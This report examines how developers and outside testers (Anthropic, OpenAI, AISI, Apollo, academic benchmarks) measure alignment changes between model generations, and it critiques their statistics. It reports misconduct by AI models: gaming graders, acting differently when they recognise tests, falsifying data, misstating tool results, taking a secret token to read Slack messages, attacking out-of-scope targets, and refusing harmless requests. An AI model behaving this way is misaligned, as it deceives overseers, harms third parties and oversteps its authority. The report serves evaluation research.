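| Opus 4.6 | "comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on most core safety and safety-adjacent properties" | The model more often took unapproved shortcuts in computer-use tasks |
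| Mythos Preview | "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior" | Some risks from misalignment are "non-negligible" |
| Opus 4.8 | "broadly in line with the more capable Mythos Preview" | The model speculated more about graders during training |
| Mythos 5 | "slightly behind Mythos Preview" | The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions |
| Opus 5 | "largely better aligned than Mythos 5" | It did slightly worse on explicit constraints and refusing harmless requests |

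In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model improves on Sonnet 4.6 but falls short of recent Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's willingness to report a lower ranking makes its favourable claims more credible.

Anthropic suspected that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model from any developer, which is the strongest claim in the model's system card. The main audit cannot support the claim because Anthropic designed it for Claude models. The evidence came mostly from a smaller public test.

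A model can misbehave less often per session and still be involved in more incidents if it is used more widely. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post with an excerpt from the card, describes "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in Mythos Preview. As a result, Anthropic used the model more widely than earlier ones, often with more freedom and less supervision. But its rare failures included actions that Anthropic found quite concerning. Anthropic reported that reckless use of tools became less common in the audit even as incidents increased. It attributed the increase mainly to wider use and partly to worse behaviour in earlier versions.

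The audit also missed some of the worst behaviour. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours, partly with an enlarged audit. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says this is because the investigator struggles to simulate very long sessions and because finding rare behaviours requires many transcripts.

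In June, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The card's summary originally described the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected on 25 June. A model can rank high on alignment and still pose a higher overall risk if it is more capable and has more access.

### The critique of the Opus 4.8 card

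A critique of the Opus 4.8 card from June 2026 argues that Anthropic's conclusions are sometimes more confident than its methods justify, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. One objection is that the judges in the Opus 4.8 audit, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, are also Claude models and may share its blind spots. If two judges each miss 20% of deceptive transcripts and their errors are independent, both will miss the same transcript 4% of the time. If their blind spots are identical, both will miss the same 20%, and the second judge will catch nothing that the first missed.

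Anthropic has checked for the related problem of a model favouring its own answers. When it used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 as separate investigators and judges, neither appeared to favour itself. In the Opus 4.8 audit, switching investigators never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant advantage for the other. Mythos 5 was the only judge for the Opus 5 results and rated Opus 5 as largely better aligned than itself, which also counts against simple favouritism. None of these checks would reveal an error that all Claude models share.

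Such an error would distort the comparison with Opus 4.7 most if Opus 4.8 deceived in ways a Claude judge is less likely to notice. People or another developer's model could test this directly by regrading a sample of transcripts from both models.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions. Its review called the draft broadly accurate but recommended acknowledging that the assessment had no specific test for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well to score well in training. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally measure this better. Using another Claude model as a reviewer adds limited independence. For example, when Mythos Preview was not told to avoid earlier reviews, it found the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar text.

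The critique's second objection is that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, which can make a model behave better in tests than in use. The audit's measure counts only cases where the model says it may be in a test. Anthropic therefore asked Opus 4.8 how likely various transcripts were to be synthetic and compared its answers with those for 89 real internal sessions. The model easily recognised fully simulated sessions but had more trouble with those that continued real work in a coding sandbox.

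Anthropic calls this result concerning because it had put more effort into realism here than in most alignment tests it knows of. It adds that the model was making a relative judgement when asked, which does not mean it would conclude on its own that a session was a test. In a further experiment, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, deception, omissions and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. Suppressing one of the meaningless signals used as a control reduced explicit mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the evaluation awareness signals did, so the cause of the changes is uncertain.

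These findings suggest that Opus 4.8's scores are probably somewhat too favourable. They are weaker evidence against its improvement over Opus 4.7, because evaluation awareness may have raised that model's scores too. To correct the comparison, Anthropic would need to estimate how much evaluation awareness affected each model's scores.

The remaining objection is that a judge that reads transcripts can miss motives the model never writes down. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes and was trying to exploit one in about 0.5%. The 0.1% and 0.5% rates come from different methods, and Anthropic considers some of the internal cases benign, so the fivefold gap is only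 suggestive.

This limitation matters most for traits such as hidden goals. It matters less when a model helps with fraud, because the harmful answer is in the transcript whatever the model was thinking. Anthropic also reports that the increase in speculation about graders did not lead to more unwanted behaviour in its tests.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tested the audit more directly by applying it to models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The audit identified these models when a human reviewer was involved, but the scores alone could not reliably distinguish some of them from models that were merely erratic. A low average score is therefore more convincing when people have also read the transcripts.

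The Opus 5 card addresses only some of the critique's concerns. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 reasoned significantly less about pleasing graders than the other models and less often mentioned being tested. It says it is unclear why Opus 5 mentioned testing less, and that the judge may miss considerations the model doesn't write down. The main audit still used only Claude models as investigators and judge.

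### What outsiders can check with Petri

Petri is an open-source package that Anthropic adapted from its audit. An outsider can use it to run the same kind of investigation on models from different developers, with public scenarios and simulated users and tools. Anthropic has reported Petri results alongside its own audit:

| Card | Investigators | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 |
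| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

Each transcript's score is the average of scores from three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This addresses the objection to relying on a single model family more directly than adding another Claude judge would. On these tests, Opus 4.5 consistently scored better than other developers' models on safety measures, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top. Anthropic tested a pre-final version of Opus 4.5 and a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the results are not for the exact models it released. Mentions of being tested were also more frequent in Claude models' transcripts than in those of competing models, which may have improved Claude's scores.

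To check an improvement claim, an outsider can run an old and a new Claude model on the same Petri scenarios, with the same investigators and judges. Reporting each judge's scores separately would show whether the newer model scores better only when Claude is the judge. The outsider could also read the transcripts, add scenarios and repeat the test when the next model appears. This requires continued access to the older model. Anthropic's published Petri scores cannot replace such a rerun, because Anthropic changed the judges between system cards.

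Petri cannot reproduce the main audit, which covers many more scenarios and traits and includes real tools in sandboxes, copies of internal code and sessions from Anthropic's own staff. A Petri result in the cards is based on 362 investigations per model, compared with 2,300 for Mythos Preview in the main audit. If scores vary equally in both, Petri's confidence intervals are about two and a half times as wide as the main audit's. A small but real improvement in the main audit could therefore fail to show up in Petri.

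Anthropic keeps much of the internal audit private so that future models do not train on its scenarios and learn to recognise the test. Petri's public scenarios carry that risk, so a good result on them may become less informative with each generation. Anthropic could let an outside auditor test its improvement claim by running a sample of the private scenarios on two successive models and publishing only the scores.

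## Replaying real conversations with the new model

Anthropic's audit scores Claude in situations that another model sets up, so it does not show how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that frequency with deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many of the replacements break OpenAI's policies. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies.

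### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method and test it on OpenAI's Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The team, which works at OpenAI, follows five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model answer in conditions as close to ChatGPT as possible.
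3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, label each answer for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

Random sampling avoids the bias of tests that developers choose for their difficulty. Replaying the same conversations with both models also keeps changes in what users ask from being mistaken for changes in the model. The changes in what users ask can be large. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The live A/B test behind OpenAI's sycophancy claim also controlled for these changes, but it exposed real users to the new model.

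Models also have difficulty distinguishing replays from real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised nearly all of the traditional tests.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 against real traffic, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. They also checked whether the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards had predicted the same changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

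This advantage is less certain than it looks. The replays were right and the hard prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.06. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so those scores gave no basis for a prediction. Excluding extremism and including small changes, the replays were right in 17 of 24 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The clearest advantage of replays is therefore that they still work when a test is saturated.

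The real-use data also allow a check on an earlier improvement claim. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had improved significantly on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

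Both rates fell less in real conversations (14% and 26%) than on the hard prompts (100% and 72%). With roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, chance could explain both falls in real conversations. GPT-5.4 may still be much better at the hard cases, which are too rare to change the overall rate much.

Replays and hard prompts can both miss a real decline in safety. Both predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but in real use it rose by two-thirds, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

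### Forecasting the rate itself

A replay also predicts how often each fault will occur. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
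| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay did best in the first row, where it correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low, so a developer relying on it would have announced that the fault had almost disappeared, although it had become three times as common.

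Across the three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast rate was 10, the real rate might be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that high correlation could come from knowing which faults are common and which are rare, which can already be seen in the previous model's rates.

Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 replay forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change. The forecasts did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they did better in eight. That subset favours the forecasts because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

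The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, more than six weeks after launch. This second set was still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The first set was not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.64) or than estimates based on the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI predicted about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in March and revised this to 36.5, but the actual rate was 63.4.

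The team disclosed all this and corrected two mistakes that had made its method look better than it was. After the corrections, the revised forecasts beat the hard-prompt estimates (p = 0.047), but the team says this should not count as confirmation because it had already seen the outcomes.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. For example, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 in real use but only 37.6 in a replay. Comparing GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 with the real 56.0 would suggest a fall of 35%, while comparing it with the replayed 37.6 suggests a fall of 3%. In real use, the rate rose by 13%. Comparing one replay with another removes much of this bias, and OpenAI did this in the GPT-5.6 card.

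### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with two significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Sol had scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard prompts about sexual content (0.948 against 0.944), so readers would not have expected the rise from those scores alone.

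OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability (p) that chance would divide the violations between two equally safe models at least as unevenly as observed. This probability depends heavily on the number of replies. With 100,000 replies per model, sexual content would rise from 50 violations to 70, and p would be about 0.08. With 300,000 per model, the same rates would give a p of about 0.002.

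OpenAI counted a change as significant if p was below 10%, twice the usual threshold, and did not correct for testing many categories. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the research paper, and nothing had changed, it should expect up to two false alarms. OpenAI gave figures for four significant changes: the two above, a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and the fall of about 30% in misrepresented work. It is quite possible that one or two of these are due to chance.

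The lenient threshold is suitable for finding possible declines but too weak for announcing an improvement. Still, the fall in mental-health violations is more credible than it would be based on its p-value alone, because Sol also scored much higher than GPT-5.5 in simulated conversations about mental health (0.991 against 0.820).

In April, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 0.056% for GPT-5.5, or 56 per 100,000 replies. Sol's rate in July was 85% lower, at 8.6 per 100,000, but nearly all of that difference came from changes in how OpenAI made or graded the replays, or in the conversations it sampled. Harassment was not among the significant changes in July, so the new simulation must have produced a rate for GPT-5.5 fairly close to Sol's.

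For the same reason, OpenAI could not check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much that a comparison with real use would have been unfair, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. OpenAI reports no check of the July forecasts in the Astra card's sections on disallowed content and alignment. It could avoid the problem by keeping each grader and applying it to real traffic after release, even if it has since built a better one.

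OpenAI checked how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and other misaligned behaviour. These figures don't measure the forecast error for Sol, because they leave out any change in what people ask once a new model arrives. OpenAI found that the errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for chance to explain.

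### How many replies a rare violation needs

The precision of a rare rate depends on the number of violations found rather than the number of replies. If a developer finds k violations, the relative standard error is about 1/√k. A rate of 8.6 per 100,000 has a relative standard error of about 34% if it is based on 100,000 replies, and about 11% if it is based on a million.

Comparing two models takes more data. For a violation rate p, the sample needed to detect a halving, at the 5% level with 80% power, is roughly 47/p replies per model:

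| Violation rate of the older model | Replies needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 9.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million |

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays therefore cannot support a claim that a new model is less likely to cause a very rare disaster. As future work, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces. This would still miss dangers that arise only from abilities the older model lacked.

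Grading errors matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 20,000, which adds about five false violations per 100,000 replies. If the true rate falls from eight to four per 100,000, the measured rate falls from 13 to nine, so a 50% reduction looks like a 31% reduction. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than its other graders. People could check the flagged replies fairly easily because there are few of them, but finding the violations a grader missed would require reading a very large number of ordinary replies.

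### Astra's replayed coding tasks

OpenAI also replays its employees' work with the coding tool Codex. In July, it found that Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in these replays. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. This is good evidence that replaying can detect a real change in this setting.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Sol and the new model, Astra. A monitor rated the severity of each outcome from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

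Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at severity 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The ratio is 34/73, or 0.47, and if the flags are independent, the standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately:

√(1/34 + 1/73) ≈ 0.21

The flag rate fell from 0.135% to 0.063% of tasks, or by about seven flags in every 10,000. The 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 0.31 to 0.70, or a reduction of between 30% and 69%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger than OpenAI's summary suggests with "roughly half as many".

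A paired calculation might narrow this interval, while related tasks from the same project would widen it.

Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. Sol is a weak baseline here too, and OpenAI does not report GPT-5.5's result on these tasks. In April, OpenAI gave a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5, which would make Astra look six times worse, but readers can't use that earlier card's figure for comparison because OpenAI has since raised the number of categories it tracks from six to 11.

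The monitor may also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often. The whole reduction would disappear only if the monitor detected Astra's serious actions less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for deleted data or disabled safeguards, which are visible in the actions themselves, but more plausible for deception. OpenAI could ask human reviewers to read all 107 flagged cases and a sample of the tasks that the monitor passed.

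Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation for Astra's lower number of severity-3 flags. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags.

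Stated awareness could explain only a small part of the gap. If Astra had behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of tasks where it mentioned testing and exactly like Sol in the rest, it would have received about 66 flags, assuming Sol's flags were spread evenly across the tasks. It actually received 34. Unstated awareness could explain the rest of the gap only if Astra had silently recognised a large share of the remaining tasks as tests. Some silent recognition is plausible, because replays of coding work are not perfectly realistic. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol a replayed and an original version of the same task, Sol mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect imitations.

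### Later messages, simulated tools and private data

A replay normally covers only the new model's next reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user never responds to the new one, so a replay can't show whether a persistent user would eventually talk the new model into helping. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

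Tool calls are harder to replay than text because they can change things outside the conversation. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model delete real files, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. In tests with GPT-5.5, a judge mistook the replay for the original 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

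Other companies face the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the financial company Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. Nubank uses stand-ins that return invented results in place of any tool that could change an account or record. The tests have caught failed tool calls, but they can't show what the agent would do to the real systems behind the tools.

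The sample is also incomplete. OpenAI replays only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models. The research paper leaves out business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them.

Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts because they have no access to these conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, they forecast real failure rates with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to look for a large change between two models, but it is too imprecise to check a claim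 such as Sol's 10% fall in concealed uncertainty.

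## Outside tests of old and new models

Outsiders can give an old and a new model the same tasks and compare the results, though they can't replay a developer's private conversations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, were among the outside testers who had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release. Apollo found that Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than Sol did.

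### AISI's test of staying within scope

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test. A model receives a hard cybersecurity challenge and a list of the networks it may attack. Earlier attempts at the challenge have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The test measures how often the model then attacks third-party open-source software to reach its target. Another language model simulates the tools and their results, so the attacks reach no real systems. AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which are designed to block such activity.

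OpenAI included results from an early version of this test in the Astra card on 3 September 2026. AISI published results from a revised version on 28 September. The table combines them, with the decimals given in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026):

| Version and scenarios | Scope instructions | Astra | 95% interval for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
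|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Standard | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 9–15% | not reported | not reported |
| Early version | Explicit | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 0.1–1.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Revised, main results | Standard | 29.2% | 25–34% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Revised, ten most prone scenarios | Standard | 26 of 50 (52%) | 38–65% | not reported | not reported |
| Revised, ten most prone scenarios | Explicit | 4 of 49 (8%) | 3–19% | not reported | not reported |

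The intervals treat every run as independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, so the true uncertainty is larger. The interval for 29.2% also assumes about 450 runs, because AISI describes running 90 scenarios five times each to measure behaviour across the full range. Even if all five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the 95% interval for the 23-point gap between Astra and Sol would be about 12 to 34 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less certain because AISI tested that model on fewer scenarios.

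Astra's rate under the standard instructions more than doubled between the two versions. In the early version, Astra had noticed errors in the simulation. AISI then gave the simulating model tools for calculations it had been getting wrong, and prompted it to redo replies in which the tested model had noticed a mistake. The definition of a failure may also have changed. The 29.2% includes only runs that reached the most serious stage of an attack, but OpenAI does not say in the card what stage a run had to reach to count as a failure.

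The two results for explicit instructions, 8% and 0.4%, are closer than they look. For these runs, AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The 8% comes from the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. If the other 90 scenarios had produced no attacks, the rate across all 100 would be about 0.8%, close to the 0.4% in the card.

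AISI considers simulation awareness the test's main limitation. In its reasoning, Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, apparently more often than Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and it sometimes cited the artificial setting as a reason to attack. This may explain part of the increase from one model to the next. However, Astra attacked more often in a more realistic simulation, which suggests that recognizing the simulation was not its only reason to attack. This is not strong evidence, because AISI changed other things at the same time.

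Souly and colleagues give further reasons for concern. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the simulation errors it claimed to have found did not exist. For example, it counted 63 characters in a string of 64. Attacking outsiders also broke the instructions, whether or not the outsiders were simulated.

### How the result bears on "better aligned"

OpenAI states in the Astra card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test with an off-limits target, Sol attacked the target in more than half of runs and Astra never did. AISI also used difficult cybersecurity problems, but found that Sol was better than Astra at staying within scope.

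Both results can be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI put its off-limits target inside the evaluation's own infrastructure, while the targets in AISI's test belonged to third parties on a simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave evaluation infrastructure alone without learning to respect every boundary. Most of AISI's scenarios also started with a summary of many hours of failed work, unlike OpenAI's test.

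Sol's lower rate may partly reflect lower skill, since a less able model can be just as willing to attack and still complete fewer attacks. A run counts towards the 6.3% only if the model gets through the earlier stages of an attack, and some runs reached their limit before that. In a separate AISI test of hacking ability, both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For an outsider whose software is the target, though, the number of completed attacks matters more than the reason for it.

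AISI's finding is compatible with OpenAI's measurements of ordinary coding work, where serious misbehaviour fell by about half, but it shows that the claim about authorised scope is too broad. Readers of the card could not have known this at launch, because OpenAI reported AISI's rate for Astra but not for Sol. It is unclear from the card whether AISI had already tested Sol by then.

AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research in a simulated AI company, and found no cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, had already reported no confirmed sabotage by four other frontier models. If older models have no failures on a test, it can show that a newer model is worse but not that it is better.

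### Apollo's test of falsified data

OpenAI reports that Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. In one of them, a simulated research task about AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100.

| Model | Runs with falsified labels | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 27–46% |
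| GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11–0.27% |

The intervals are far apart, so Astra clearly behaved better on this task. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the prompt included an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems. That puts its rate under those conditions below about 0.015%. Astra's few falsifications were still serious because, in answering some follow-up questions, it repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

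Apollo nevertheless believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment or misalignment. One reason is that the testing lasted three days, with high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of them. The other is evaluation awareness. With reasoning effort one step below the maximum, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not make the same comparison with Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

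Stated awareness alone can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If Astra had recognised the test in half of the 10,000 runs without failing in any of them, its 17 failures would all come from the other 5,000. That is a rate of 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. For Astra to be as dishonest as Sol whenever it did not recognise the test, it would need to have recognised it in all but about 47 runs, or 99.5% of the time. A model might notice more tests than it mentions in writing, but a recognition rate that high would be remarkable.

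Apollo's caution is more justified when the result is used as evidence about alignment in general. Running one task 10,000 times gives a precise rate for that task, but it doesn't sample 10,000 different situations. OpenAI gives no rates for the other five environments.

### Nine pairs of models under pressure to meet a target

Academic researchers have compared old and new models from a wider range of developers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, a public set of 40 office, laboratory and hospital scenarios. In each, a model works on a sandboxed computer toward a performance target that it may not be able to reach honestly. For example, a model must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients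 on file.

Each scenario has two versions. One demands the result outright, and the other only describes it as desirable, which gives 80 runs per model. Up to four language models grade each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct. The researchers ran nine pairs of older and newer models on the same scenarios:

| Family | Older and newer version | Misconduct, older | Misconduct, newer | Change (points) | Mean severity |
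|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | 1.56 to 2.56 |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | 0.39 to 0.71 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | 1.76 to 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | 1.47 to 1.34 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | 0.07 to 0.01 |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | 1.96 to 0.92 |
| Minimax M | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | 1.68 to 1.37 |
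| Qwen (large) | 3-Max, 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | 1.49 to 1.18 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | 2.35 to 1.82 |

Misconduct fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT were larger than sampling noise could explain. With 80 runs per model and a misconduct rate near 30%, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. The GPT rise was smaller than that, but it still exceeded sampling noise because GPT-5.1 started from a very low rate.

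Mean severity fell in seven of the nine families, including two in which the misconduct rate rose slightly. For GLM, Minimax and Gemini, the fall was larger than noise. Their developers could claim an improvement in severity but not in the misconduct rate.

The GPT result is the most relevant to OpenAI's cards, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came between the two models tested, so readers can't tell which release brought the increase. When GPT-5.5 later judged its own runs, it labelled 14 of its 17 cases of misconduct as unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains few of them.

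A different choice of scenarios could have changed the results considerably. In two of the 40 scenarios, a model checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report. The tested models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. A different mix of such scenarios would give different rates and might give a different ranking.

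Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the grading models' verdicts by hand, but at least three of the four graders were on the same side of the misconduct threshold in 96.5% of runs. Four of the newer models, including GPT-5.5, also served as graders. The researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own runs, so three graders scored GPT-5.5 while apparently four scored GPT-5.1. This probably matters little, because including the self-assessments would have changed the result in only 1.9% of those four models' runs.

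### Four generations of Gemma

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the launch version years later. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) uses this to compare four generations of Google's open model Gemma. An automated search started from public test prompts and developed a separate collection of jailbreaks against each model. Mitra repeated the search three times per model with different random seeds. An attack counted as successful if a grading model judged that the response was not a refusal and contained harmful content.

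| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Successful attacks, mean | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Attacks the model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful responses to the original prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than its predecessor and its successor in all three searches, but Mitra does not claim that the difference is statistically significant. With three seeds per model, six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups as completely as the observed results do. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. A fourth seed per model would have lowered this minimum to 0.03.

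Results from the original prompts, without any search, may be stronger evidence. Mitra sent 400 of these prompts to each model. If the prompts are independent, the rise from 5.2% for Gemma 2 to 11.3% for Gemma 3 gives a p-value of about 0.002 in an unpaired test. That calculation assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, which is doubtful because a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 verdicts of "harmful".

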